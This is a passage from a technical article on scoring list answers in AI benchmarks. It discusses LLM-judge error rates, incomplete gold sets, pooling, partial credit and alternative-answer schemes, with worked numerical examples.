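If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the bias. With equal-sized sets, the true F1 is the measured F1 minus a, divided by 1 − r − a. In the fourth row, this gives (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.30. The rates must be measured on the system being scored, because a system that adds explanations may have more false rejects than one that gives bare names.

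One-to-one matching also limits false accepts. With four gold answers, the judge checks at most four pairs, however long the reply is. If the judge instead compared every proposed item with every gold answer and wrongly accepted 5% of pairs, a wrong item would have about a 19% chance of being accepted for at least one of the four.

Even a low false-accept rate matters when wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. For the spouse questions in *Inside-Out*, the judge accepted an estimated 130 of more than 311,000 wrong answers, or 0.04%, but those 130 made up 4% of all the answers it accepted.

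The estimate that this judge accepted nearly every correct answer is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues checked 540 of the answers it had rejected, across all four types of question, and found no correct ones. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about half a percent. At that rate, the rejected answers about spouses would include around 1,700 correct ones, half as many as the judge accepted. Gekhman and colleagues also dropped any question on which the judge reported an error, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

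### Smaller judges and clearer instructions

The choice of judge made little difference on ListQA. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored Claude Opus 4.6's replies with three smaller judges, the smallest with 4 billion parameters. The model's overall F1 ranged from 34.5% to 36.2%, and the scores on individual questions differed by about 0.02 on average. Running the same judge five times changed the overall score by at most 0.17 points.

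Small judges therefore seem good enough for this task. Their agreement doesn't prove they are right, since they all follow the same instructions and may make the same mistakes. The 1.7-point range between judges is also wider than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 (35.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (33.9%) without thinking, so two systems should be compared using the same judge.

Better instructions may help more than a larger judge. The ListQA prompt accepts "Malia Obama" with a birthday that isn't in the gold answer, but rejects "New England Patriots" with the right years and some extra career statistics, because the statistics can't be checked against the gold answer. It also requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but accepts 1.75 metres where the gold answer is 1.73. These conflicting examples leave the judge without a consistent rule for borderline cases. Gekhman and colleagues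 got poor results from simpler prompts and switched to a short decision procedure. For spouses, the judge checks that both answers refer to people, then whether they are the same person, and double-checks before rejecting.

No instructions can help with an answer that is correct but recorded nowhere, because there is nothing for the judge to match it to.

### Partial credit for near misses

All the rules so far treat a pair as either a match or not. Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic F1 Scores*, argue that this is too strict for subjective labels such as emotions. If the gold label is "anger", "disgust" is a smaller mistake than "joy". Their score needs a table with the similarity of every two labels, from 0 to 1, and has two steps:

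- *Semantic precision*: for each proposed label, take its highest similarity to any gold label, then average.
- *Semantic recall*: for each gold label, take its highest similarity to any proposed label, then average.

Semantic F1 is the harmonic mean of semantic precision and semantic recall. Suppose the gold set is {anger, joy}, the reply is {disgust}, and disgust has a similarity of 0.8 to anger and 0 to joy. Semantic precision is 0.8, semantic recall is 0.4 and Semantic F1 is 0.53, while ordinary F1 is 0. Semantic F1 equals ordinary F1 if every label has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to all others.

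Chochlakis and colleagues reject one-to-one matching because it has to discard one of two equally good near misses. If the gold set is {anger} and the reply gives two labels close to anger, only one can get credit. The objection is fair for emotions, where the two labels mean nearly the same thing. For lists of facts, the two-step formula has the same weakness as many-to-one matching. Nine wordings of "Patriots" would hide one wrong team in the precision score, so the scorer would have to merge duplicates first.

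Their best evidence for partial credit comes from conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Six language models labelled the emotions in each turn, and the researchers used the labels to predict whether the persuasion worked. With one set of emotion labels, models with higher Semantic F1 on a separate emotion test produced labels that gave better predictions, while ordinary F1 showed no such relationship. Six models is a small sample, though. When the researchers shuffled the similarity table, Semantic F1 was no better than ordinary F1 at separating small mistakes from large ones, so its advantage there depends on having a sensible table.

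Similarity scores can also be hard to interpret. In one of the study's simulations, 24 labels are arranged in a circle, with a similarity of 1 for identical labels, 0.5 for labels a quarter of the circle apart and 0 for opposite ones. When the gold set has one label, a random guess scores 0.5 on average.

For factual questions, a near miss is often simply wrong. Any measure based on meaning will rate two NFL teams as similar. Suppose the similarity between any two teams is 0.7. Answering the Tom Brady question with "Jacksonville Jaguars" and "Chicago Bears" then gets a Semantic F1 of 0.70, though both answers are wrong. Partial credit makes sense when acting on the near miss would have nearly the same result as acting on the right answer. A scorer could limit partial credit to answers that are true but less specific, such as "marble" for "Tuckahoe marble", and give every other inexact answer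 0.

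## When the gold set leaves out correct answers

A correct answer counts as a false positive if the gold set lacks it. Suppose whoever recorded the answers to the Four Corners question forgot New Mexico. A reply with all four states then has a precision of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86, while a reply that omits New Mexico scores 1 on both. Someone would soon notice a missing state, but an omission from a longer list, such as one of forty films or one of two hundred takeovers, can go unnoticed for years.

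### Random omissions

In the simplest case, the gold set holds a random share c of the correct answers. Let t be the number of correct answers that exist, and suppose a reply has p answers, of which k are correct. On average, ck of those k answers are in the gold set, which has ct members. Therefore

measured precision = ck / p = c × true precision

measured recall = ck / ct = true recall

If the gold set contains only a fraction c of the correct answers, measured precision is c times the true precision. Measured recall is right on average, though it can be far off on a single question with few recorded answers. For example, if a system has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and the gold set contains 70% of the correct answers, measured precision is 0.63 and measured recall is still 0.6, so F1 falls from 0.72 to 0.61. With the same gold set, a perfect reply gets an F1 of only 2c/(1 +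 c), or 0.82.

Omissions from the gold set lower only precision, so they reduce the F1 of long lists more than that of short ones. Suppose a question has ten correct answers. A reply that lists six of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.75, while one that lists all ten plus four wrong answers has an F1 of 0.83. If the gold set contains only a random half of the correct answers, the shorter reply has the higher expected score, 0.55 compared with 0.53.

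An incomplete gold set also changes the half-of-F1 rule. A candidate with a chance q of being correct has only a chance cq of being in the gold set, so adding it raises measured F1 on average only if cq is more than half the measured F1. For the system above, q has to exceed 44%, compared with 36% under a complete gold set. A developer who tunes a system on incomplete gold sets will therefore get lists that are too short.

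### Systems that know more than the annotators

Omissions from the gold set are rarely random, and when they aren't, measured recall can be wrong as well. Suppose a question has ten correct answers and the gold set has six of them. System X gives five answers. Four are correct, and all four are in the gold set. System Y gives eight answers, all correct, but only four are in the gold set.

| System | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
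|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Y found twice as many correct answers as X and made no mistakes, yet X has the higher measured F1 because it found exactly the kind of answer that the annotators found. X and Y each have four matches, so their measured recall is the same. If the omissions were random, X would average 2.4 matches and Y 4.8, and Y would have the higher F1, at 0.69 compared with 0.44 for X.

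People who write gold sets tend to record answers that are famous or easy to look up, so they can miss correct ones. A system that searches the same obvious places will find the same answers. A system that searches further gets no credit for the extra correct answers it finds, and each one lowers its precision. Gold sets are therefore least reliable for the strongest systems, which are usually the ones people most want to compare.

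*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) measured this effect in document search by examining a common shortcut in tests of conversational question answering. If none of the five documents a search method returns is in the gold set, the shortcut treats the answer as missing and counts declining as the correct response. An LLM judge read the documents returned by four search methods of increasing strength. When none of the five was in the gold set, the judge still found the answer in 28% of cases for the weakest method and 72% for the strongest. Where the judge gave a clear yes or no, the shortcut's assumption was right 68% of the time for the weakest method and 10% for the strongest.

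Much of that last drop occurs because a strong search method rarely misses the answer altogether, so the few results without a gold document mostly do contain the answer. A further test suggests that the answers were there, rather than the judge being too generous. A small language model answered 62–67% of the questions correctly from these documents, and 1% without any documents. On MTRAG, another benchmark, where human annotators picked the gold documents, the shortcut's accuracy fell from 72% to 50%.

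Kochergin and Konovalov also cite work by Orion Weller and colleagues, who found that 50% of the unjudged documents in an older ranking model's top ten results were relevant, compared with 86–88% for models that reason before ranking.

### Missing captions and missing facts

The share of correct answers that a gold set leaves out varies widely. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that careful re-annotation added only 5.1% to the labels in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 8.6% to those in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. In other datasets, most of the correct answers are missing.

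MS-COCO is a standard collection of photographs, each with five captions. In the usual test, a model gets a caption and has to find the photograph it was written for. A caption about a man holding a tennis racquet may fit dozens of photographs, but only one counts as correct.

In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for correct matches that the gold sets had left out. They took the five best matches from each of five models for about 2,600 captions and photographs. Crowd workers then judged 43,200 of the resulting pairs and accepted about half. By these judgments, the original gold sets were about 97% precise but had only 14% of the matching photographs for each caption and 21% of the matching captions for each photograph. The 14% and 21% are probably too high, because the workers never saw matches that all five models had missed.

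If a gold set held 14% of the correct answers and the omissions were random, a perfect system's precision would be limited to 0.14. MS-COCO tests avoid this limit by checking only whether the recorded match is ranked first, or in the first few places, but omissions can still distort the ranking of models. Chun and colleagues rescored 25 models with missing matches added and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.47, so about a quarter of all pairs of models swapped places. The added matches explain only part of this change, because the new score also uses a different formula that rewards finding all the matches. When the score still measured only whether the top result was correct, tau was 0.72, and about one pair in seven swapped places.

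The gold sets in REBEL, a dataset for extracting facts from text, include wrong answers as well as leaving out correct ones. Heuristics rather than people matched the facts to the texts. Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, checked 50 texts by hand and found that about 70% of the facts in the texts were missing from the gold sets, and about 45% of the gold facts weren't in the texts. Wrong gold facts lower the recall of systems that correctly leave them out and raise the precision of systems that repeat them.

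Josifoski and colleagues then re-annotated 360 texts and scored the original gold sets against the new annotation, as if they were a system's output. Precision was 92.7%, recall 60.7% and F1 73.8%. F1 stays the same if the two sets are swapped, so a system that extracted exactly the facts in the new annotation would get an F1 of only 73.8% on the original benchmark.

The original gold sets contained about 30% of the facts in the first check and 61% in the second. The samples are too large for sampling error to explain that gap, so it probably comes from differences in what the annotators counted as a fact in the text.

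One of the models that Josifoski and colleagues trained on synthetic data also had a higher F1 averaged over relations than the original gold sets, 51.0% to 43.8%. The margins of error overlap, and the gold sets still had a higher pooled F1. But the gold sets can't reliably rank a model that is even close to them in quality.

### QUEST-LOFT-128K-Revised

QUEST is a benchmark of questions with several answers. A program built the questions from Wikipedia categories, such as "Crime novels set in Japan", and raters then checked whether the documents supported the answers. A novel that fits the question but is missing from the category never becomes a gold answer.

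While examining a system's errors on a 100-question version of this benchmark, three Google DeepMind researchers found that many of its supposed mistakes were correct. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* describes how they rebuilt the gold sets. For each question, they gathered the old gold answers and the answers of every system they were testing. They checked each candidate against its Wikipedia page and other sources, such as the film database IMDb, and put it in one of three classes:

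- *Match*: the answer clearly fits the question.
- *No match*: it clearly doesn't.
- *Debatable*: there are good arguments on both sides.

Before scoring, they removed debatable answers from both the gold set and the reply, so naming one neither helps nor hurts.

The published list has 208 matches, 39 debatable answers and 26 old gold answers that the researchers rejected. One rejected answer is the comedy *Anchorman*, which the old gold set listed as a non-supernatural fantasy film about televised people. *Madame Bovary* is a debatable answer to the question about social psychology books of the 1850s. Twelve of the 100 questions have no clear match left, so their scores depend on the rule for scoring empty gold sets.

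Earlier work mainly used subspan exact match, which gives credit only if a reply includes the whole gold set. A system that read the entire collection of documents scored 0.28 under the old gold sets and 0.50 under the new ones. A system that first searched for relevant documents went from 0.35 to 0.55. The researchers conclude that a third or more of the original errors came from wrong or debatable gold answers, though by these figures failures fell by 31% for both systems. Some of that drop may come from rerunning the systems, because the researchers also changed how the documents were presented.

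These gains must come from the answers that the researchers removed, because adding an answer to a gold set can only make it harder to include the whole set. The gains are therefore little evidence of how missing answers affect scores. Missing answers affect precision and F1, but the study reports neither under the old gold sets. The search-based system stayed ahead of the other one, although a gap of 0.05 on 100 questions could easily be due to chance. The other 16 methods have scores only under the new gold sets, so it is unclear whether the revision changed their ranking.

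The best F1 under the new gold sets is 0.83, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.82. The high precision is credible because a person looked at every answer these systems gave. The precision score of a system tested later would be less credible, since any answer that isn't on the published list counts as wrong.

### QO-Bench

Some researchers accept that their gold sets are incomplete and choose a score that allows for this. *QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 785 questions about corporate events, such as which companies bought others in both 2012 and 2022. Systems answer them from 22,984 news articles.

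A commercial database listed 16,414 events of the right kinds. To limit the cost, Zhang and colleagues examined 1,376 of them and kept an event only if three LLM judges all agreed that some article described it. That left 614 events. Human annotators checked 221 of the accepted event-article pairs, two people per pair, and both confirmed 208 (94.1%). They didn't check rejected pairs, so the number of real events that the judges rejected is unknown.

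Because the gold sets are precise but incomplete, Zhang and colleagues use recall as the main score. They treat an answer outside the gold set as "unjudged, not wrong", so measured precision is a lower bound on true precision. For one question about 2013, the gold set lists two companies, BGC and Nasdaq. One system also named Trimble, which announced and completed acquisitions that year, and this lowered the system's measured precision.

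That system turns the articles into a database and queries it. Its database has 3,465 events, 5.6 times as many as the gold sets draw on. It ranks second on recall but fourth on F1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to real events outside the gold sets, but their precision and F1 also leave out empty replies. The last column of the table counts those replies as 0:

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Empty replies | F1 with empty replies as 0 |
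|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the right articles | 52.2% | 78.3% | 66.5% | 17.1% | 55% |
| Database built from the articles | 37.9% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 11.8% | 28% |
| One search, then an answer | 25.2% | 45.2% | 38.6% | 32.7% | 26% |
| Several searches, then an answer | 23.9% | 42.1% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 21% |

The database is second again when the average includes empty replies. The incomplete gold sets lower its precision, but its fall to fourth place depends on how the average treats systems that often give no answer.

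Recall is weak as a main score because a system can raise it by naming every company it knows. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the length of each reply with that of the gold set. Most systems' lists were too short. The database's typical list was 1.75 times as long as the gold set, and 42% of its lists were more than twice as long. Its lead on recall may be partly due to these longer lists, and the published scores don't distinguish real extra events from errors.

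Recall may also be biased here. The gold sets contain only events that one article describes clearly enough to convince three judges. Systems probably find those more easily than events that an article mentions in passing, so their recall over all real events is probably lower than the figures in the table.

### Pooling

The usual way to fill gaps in a gold set is *pooling*, as in the QUEST-LOFT revision and *ECCV Caption*. Researchers collect the answers of several systems, have people judge them and add the correct ones to the gold set. This takes far fewer judgments than checking every possible answer. In *ECCV Caption*, the sampled captions and photographs could form about 40 million pairs, and workers judged about one in a thousand.

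Pooling favours the systems that contribute answers to the pool. In the example with ten correct answers, Y found all four that the gold set lacked. If X and Y both contribute, the gold set gains those four and both systems get their true scores, 0.53 for X and 0.89 for Y. If only X contributes, the gold set still has six answers and Y still scores lower than X, 0.57 to 0.73.

Chun and colleagues tested this by changing which models supplied matches for their pool, and the ranking of the tested models changed too. They found that using several different models reduces the bias. Some bias may remain in the final ranking, where BLIP, the best model on the old MS-COCO score, fell below VSRN, which had helped supply the pool. BLIP's correct matches would usually count as wrong if none of the five pool models had put them in its top five. However, one of those five, a version of CLIP, finished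 third from the bottom, so supplying matches for the pool did not guarantee a good score.

A researcher can estimate how much an incomplete gold set lowers a new system's score by removing the answers that only one older system contributed, then scoring that older system again. If its F1 drops by 0.10, a new system of similar quality would probably lose about as much. The test works best if the pool includes strong systems, because weak ones contribute few answers that the others missed.

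Cost also limits the size of the pool. Chun and colleagues estimated that covering every caption and photograph in the test set would cost almost $60,000, 16 times what their sample cost.

### Judging the unmatched answers

A new system gets a fairer score if someone judges each of its unmatched answers. This is harder than matching because the judge has to establish whether the answer is true, with no recorded answer to compare it with. An LLM judge costs less than a human one but can accept a plausible falsehood, especially if it makes the same factual error as the system.

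Judging each system's answers afresh corrects precision but not necessarily recall. In the example, Y's precision rises from 0.50 to 1 once a judge accepts its four unmatched answers. If recall still uses the old gold set, it stays at 0.67 for both systems, and Y leads on F1 by 0.80 to 0.73. The order is now right, but the gap is 0.07 when it should be 0.36. To correct recall too, the scorer has to add the four answers to the gold set and rescore X. Every new system can then change the scores of all the earlier ones, so a public ranking needs numbered versions of its gold sets.

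It is often enough to judge a sample. If v is the share of unmatched answers in the sample that are correct, then

estimated precision = measured precision + (1 − measured precision) × v

*When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that extract facts from documents. Two LLM judges found that 20.5% of the facts marked wrong for Qwen3.5-27B were in the document but missing from the gold set. Counting those facts as correct would raise the model's precision from 0.42 to 0.54. For GPT-4.1, the share was 15.8%, and precision would rise from 0.31 to 0.42. The margin of error on Qwen's share is about four percentage points either way, which puts its corrected precision between 0.51 and 0.56. That margin covers only sampling error, and the judges' own errors could be larger because no person checked their verdicts.

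Lin and colleagues also tried a later edition of the dataset, to which other researchers had added 4,719 facts. None of these matched the thousands of facts that the two models had proposed but the dataset lacked. The additions all concerned pairs of entities that already had a recorded relation, while the models' missing facts concerned other pairs. Precision rose by less than 0.01 for both models. Enlarging a gold set without checking what systems propose can therefore take a lot of work and barely change measured precision.

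Each system needs its own sample, because v differs between systems. In the search study by Kochergin and Konovalov, the share of false alarms rose from 28% for the weakest method to 72% for the strongest. Applying the weakest method's correction to all four methods would have left the strongest with most of its penalty. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend that anyone who keeps the shortcut report its accuracy on a checked sample for each search method.

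The result also depends on what counts as missing. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that lists weaknesses in scientific papers. The researchers checked 100 of its outputs that had no match in the gold set and considered 67 of them valid. Of those, 27 were plausible concerns that nobody had recorded. The other 40 were matching problems rather than omissions from the gold set, because they gave more detail than the gold answer. For example, an output might name one missing experiment where the gold answer said that the experiments were insufficient. If half of a system's outputs matched the gold set and the rest were like this sample, its estimated precision would be 0.84 counting all 67 as correct and 0.64 counting only the 27. The researchers were also judging their own system. It would be better to mix the outputs of several systems and hide which one each came from.

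### Ignoring unjudged answers

Another option is to leave unjudged answers out of the calculation. In 2004, Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees proposed bpref, a score for search engines' ranked results that uses only judged documents. The score falls when documents judged irrelevant rank above those judged relevant.

For a set of answers, the equivalent is to divide the number judged correct by the number judged either correct or wrong. This requires a record of wrong answers, which an ordinary gold set doesn't include. The QUEST-LOFT revision treats debatable answers similarly, but still counts unlisted answers as wrong.

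Leaving unjudged answers out of the calculation is risky because they may be wrong. If a reply has four recorded answers and 46 made-up ones that nobody has judged, its precision is 4/4. In the earlier example, Y's precision would correctly rise to 1, but so would X's if nobody had judged its one wrong answer. The score is reliable only if nearly all the answers have been judged, so a researcher should report the share that were judged alongside it. With only the gold answers judged, that share would be 80% for X and 50% for Y.

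Ignoring answers that aren't in the gold set is too easy to exploit in a public ranking, because a developer could add any number of obscure guesses without lowering the system's score. Checking a sample of the unlisted answers is safer, since the guesses would turn up in the sample.

### Closed questions

Benchmark designers can avoid many omissions by asking questions that clearly define which answers count. DeepSearchQA's prompt about countries with one to two million people names the World Bank's data for 2023, so an annotator can check every row of the table and include each country that qualifies. A vaguer question, such as "Which countries have a small population?", has no complete answer. For a few tasks, a program can compute every acceptable answer.

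Naming a source also settles disputes about the gold answer. If the World Bank's figure for a country is wrong, the gold answer is still right, because the question asks what the World Bank reports. But this narrows the test to whether a system can find a table and filter it. The results are little evidence of how well the system answers questions for which no such table exists, such as the weaknesses of a paper or the possible recipes for a material.

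Even a precise rule can leave out correct answers if the data behind it are incomplete. In QO-Bench, a program computes every gold answer from the event records without error, but Trimble is missing because the records are incomplete. A date in the question also fixes the answer only if the source stays the same. Statistical agencies revise past figures, so a country's population for the same date may be 1.99 million in one release and 2.01 million in the next. The benchmark therefore needs an archived copy of the source, though a system that answers from the live website may still lose points for using the revised figures.

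## When any one acceptable answer is enough

Suppose a question has five acceptable answers and the user needs only one. One system gives a single acceptable answer, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/5 and its F1 is 0.33. Another gives four acceptable answers and a wrong one, and its F1 is 0.80. Yet the first reply is safer for this user, because an answer picked at random from the second has a 20% chance of being wrong.

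F1 penalizes a single good answer for low recall, even though this user didn't ask for a list. If a question has g acceptable answers, giving one of them earns an F1 of 2/(1 + g), which is 0.33 with five acceptable answers and 0.10 with twenty. The score therefore falls as the question gets easier. Filling gaps in the gold set lowers it further. If annotators find five more acceptable answers to the question that had five, the same reply's F1 drops from 0.33 to 0.18.

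Few gold sets come with a note on whether all their members are required or any one is enough. Those built from input groups usually contain alternatives, since a chemist needs only one recipe for a material and a clerk gives a customer only one reply. Each record shows that its own output was enough. Recall against the union of the outputs then measures what share of the options a system lists, and its users may not need a full list.

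One remedy is to record the number of answers the user needs, n, with each gold set, much as William Cooper proposed for search queries. Recall then becomes

recall = min(m, n) / n

where m is the number of matches. If n equals the size of the gold set, this is ordinary recall. If n is 1, a single match is enough, and the two replies above get an F1 of 1.00 and 0.89. The formula also covers requests in between, such as "Name three films by this director".

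### Alternatives in word-sense tagging

The distinction came up early in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Annotators sometimes gave one word two senses. *Tagger Evaluation Given Hierarchical Tag Sets* (Melamed and Resnik, 2000) proposed treating the two senses as alternatives, so that a system is right if it picks either.

They started from an earlier score for words with one correct sense, which is the probability that the system gives to that sense. In their example, the word is "interest" in the sense of a stake or share. Four imaginary systems all prefer the sense of interest on a loan, so exact match gives each of them 0. But they give the correct sense probabilities of 0.42, 0.05, 0.24 and 0, and the score preserves these differences. When a word has several correct senses, the score is the total probability on any of them:

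score = P(c₁) + P(c₂) + … + P(c_C)

If a system lists several senses without probabilities, the scorer gives each an equal share of the probability. If m of the p senses are acceptable, the score is m/p, which is precision. For plain lists, treating the gold set as alternatives therefore means ignoring recall. The two replies at the start of this section get 1.00 and 0.80.

The score doesn't reward hedging. Suppose a system estimates that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it puts all the probability on the more likely answer, its expected score is 0.60. This suits a user who will act on one answer, but it makes the score a poor test of whether the reported probabilities match the system's estimates.

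Melamed and Resnik acknowledge that nobody may know whether an annotator who gave two senses meant "either" or "both". They choose "either" because it gives systems "the benefit of the doubt". That is too generous for a question that requires every correct answer, because "Arizona" alone would get full marks on the Four Corners question. Melamed and Resnik also note that their method doesn't apply to systems that give several senses and mean all of them.

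Another difficulty is that the annotators were told to give alternatives when they were unsure which sense applied. Two recorded senses may therefore mean that both fit, or that one is wrong and the annotator couldn't tell which.

### MAFALDA: alternatives written into the gold set

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) presents a test in which systems find and name fallacies in texts. One text argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will also win the next one. This could be a false causality, if the first win has nothing to do with the second, or a causal oversimplification, if the first win helps but other factors matter too. If the annotators had chosen only one label, every system that gave the other would lose points for an equally good answer.

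Each item in their gold standard is a pair (g, L). The first part, g, is a span of one or more consecutive sentences, and L is the set of labels that are acceptable for it. Two further rules make the scheme more flexible:

- If L includes the special label "no fallacy" alongside a real one, the item is optional.
- If a span needs two labels, it appears in two separate items.

A system's prediction is a set P of pairs (p, l), each with a span and one label. The match score between a prediction and a gold item is

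C(p, l, g, L, h) = |p ∩ g| / h × [l ∈ L]

The bracket is 1 if the label is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The fraction measures how much the two spans overlap, with h as the length of the predicted span for precision and of the gold span for recall. Precision and recall then average the best matches:

precision = (1/|P|) × sum over (p, l) in P of the largest C(p, l, g, L, |p|) for any (g, L) in G

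recall = (1/|G⁻|) × sum over (g, L) in G⁻ of the largest C(p, l, g, L, |g|) for any (p, l) in P

Here G is the whole gold standard for the text, and G⁻ is G without the optional items. Precision is 1 if the system predicts nothing, and recall is 1 if no item is required.

One of the paper's examples is a text of four sentences, a, b, c and d. The gold standard accepts label 1 or label 2 for a and b together, and label 3 for d. A system gives five predictions, which we can score by assuming that the sentences are equally long:

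| Prediction | Best match, for precision |
|---|---|
| a, label 1 | 1 |
| a, label 2 | 1 |
| b, label 3 | 0 |
| c, label 4 | 0 |
| d, label 1 | 0 |

Precision is 2/5. The best match for the first gold item covers half its span and scores 0.5, and the second item has no match, so recall is 0.25. F1 is 0.31.

Helwe and colleagues prove that naming several alternatives for one span never raises recall, because each gold item counts only its best match. In the example, label 2 on sentence a leaves recall unchanged but raises precision. Without it, precision would be 1/4 and F1 would be 0.25. A system that makes some mistakes can therefore improve its F1 by listing extra alternatives for a span it has already labelled correctly.

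Optional items have the same effect. In another of the paper's cases, a system gets one required item right and another wrong, so its precision is 0.50. If it also labels an optional span correctly, its precision rises to 0.67. The QUEST-LOFT revision avoids this by removing debatable answers from the reply before scoring. A scorer could likewise remove predictions that match optional items.

The annotators took 130 person-hours to label 200 texts, and 65 of the spans, roughly a quarter to a third, had at least two acceptable labels. Scores were low. GPT-3.5, the best of 13 models from 2023 or earlier, had an F1 of 0.138 when choosing among 23 fallacies. Four people who labelled a sample of 20 texts averaged 0.186.

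However, 63 of the 200 texts contain no fallacy, and an empty reply gets full marks on those. If the published averages cover all 200 texts, a system that never reported a fallacy would have a mean F1 of at least 0.315, more than twice GPT-3.5's score.

To check the MAFALDA labels, Helwe and colleagues used each of the four people's labels as the gold standard in turn. The best of these had an average F1 of 0.144 with the other people's labels, compared with 0.186 for the MAFALDA labels. They take this as evidence that the MAFALDA labels are better. Some of the gap could come from the alternatives in the MAFALDA labels, since a gold standard that accepts more labels is easier to match.

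### Several required parts, each with alternatives

Many questions combine the two kinds of requirement. "Name one city in each of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania" has three required parts, and any city in the right country will do for each. To score such a question, the annotator first lists the parts and then the acceptable answers for each part. With k parts and p proposed answers,

recall = parts with at least one acceptable answer / k

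precision = proposed answers that fit some part / p

Suppose the gold set has four cities for each country and a system replies "Tallinn, Tartu, Riga, Minsk". The reply covers two of the three countries, Estonia and Latvia, so recall is 2/3. Three of its four cities are correct, so precision is 3/4 and F1 is 0.71. The formula 2m/(p + g) no longer works because it uses a single match count, m, while recall counts two countries and precision counts three cities.

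The next table compares this with ordinary F1 over a single list of all twelve cities. In the last column, matching is one-to-one, so a second city in the same country counts as an error:

| Reply | F1 over one list of 12 | F1 by parts | F1 by parts, one match each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Riga, Vilnius | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tallinn, Tartu, Riga, Minsk | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Four Estonian cities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
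| All twelve cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Ordinary F1 ranks a reply listing four Estonian cities above a complete answer. Both scores by parts give the complete answer the top score, but without the one-match rule, the reply that lists all twelve cities ties with it. The one-match rule suits a user who asked for exactly one city per country. It also stops a system from adding extra alternatives to make its mistakes a smaller share of the answer. If the user doesn't mind extra suggestions, the score without the rule is fairer.

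Sometimes one answer fits two parts of a question. California is correct for both halves of "Name one US state that borders Mexico and a different one on the Pacific coast". If the reply is "California and Texas", a scoring program that matches California to the first half can't match Texas to the second, because Texas isn't on the Pacific coast, so it counts only one part as covered. Matching Texas to the first half and California to the second covers both, so the program should use the matching that covers the most parts.

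### Scoring against complete reference answers

Scoring by parts works only if the choices are independent. In the earlier Lean example, where a proof can continue with theorems 1 and 2 together or with theorem 3 alone, the alternatives are whole sets. *Best-of-references* scoring compares the reply with each complete reference answer and keeps the highest score. A system that suggests only theorem 3 gets an F1 of 1, and one that suggests only theorem 1 gets 0.67. Both got 0.50 when the reference was the union of all three theorems.

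The choice also matters for gold sets built from input groups. In the earlier worked example, three records had the outputs {A}, {B} and {A, C}:

| Reply | F1 against the union | Best F1 against one record |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| {A, B} | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| {A, B, C} | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If each of those outputs was enough for the person who recorded it, A alone is a complete answer, so the second column is fairer. The first column is fairer if the system's task is to list every option.

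Best-of-references scoring needs a separate reference for every acceptable combination. The question about Baltic cities has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 such combinations. If annotators write down only "Tallinn, Riga, Vilnius" and "Tartu, Daugavpils, Kaunas", the correct reply "Tallinn, Daugavpils, Vilnius" gets 0.67. Listing the alternatives for each part covers all 64 combinations with twelve entries.

Scores also rise with the number of references, because another reference can raise the maximum but never lower it. If a careless reply has an independent 10% chance of matching each reference, it has a 41% chance of matching at least one of five. Scores from two benchmarks with different numbers of references per question therefore aren't directly comparable.

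### Success within k tries

Another common rule gives a system k tries and counts the question as solved if at least one try is acceptable. If each try has an independent chance s of being acceptable, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each answer independently has a probability s = 0.2 of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of k = 5 answers is acceptable is 67%. Whether that number is useful depends on whether the user can identify an acceptable answer. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run five candidate programs and keep one that passes. Someone who asks for medical advice and gets five suggestions, one of them sound, can't test them in this way.

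The table shows how the rules treat four replies to a question with five acceptable answers:

| Reply | F1 | Precision | First answer only | Any of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good answer | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| A wrong answer, then four good ones | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Four wrong answers, then a good one | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| One wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If users will act on the first answer, scoring only that answer best reflects how they use the system. The measure in the last column makes sense only when answers are easy to check, and k should be reported with any published score, because a system allowed fifty tries could solve "Name a US state that borders Mexico" by listing the states alphabetically.

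### Raters who would accept more than one answer

The same problem affects tests of LLM judges. Researchers usually ask several people to rate each item, take the majority rating as the gold label and choose the judge that agrees with it most often. But a rater who has to answer yes or no to "Is this comment toxic?" may find both answers reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared these forced choices with *response sets*, in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

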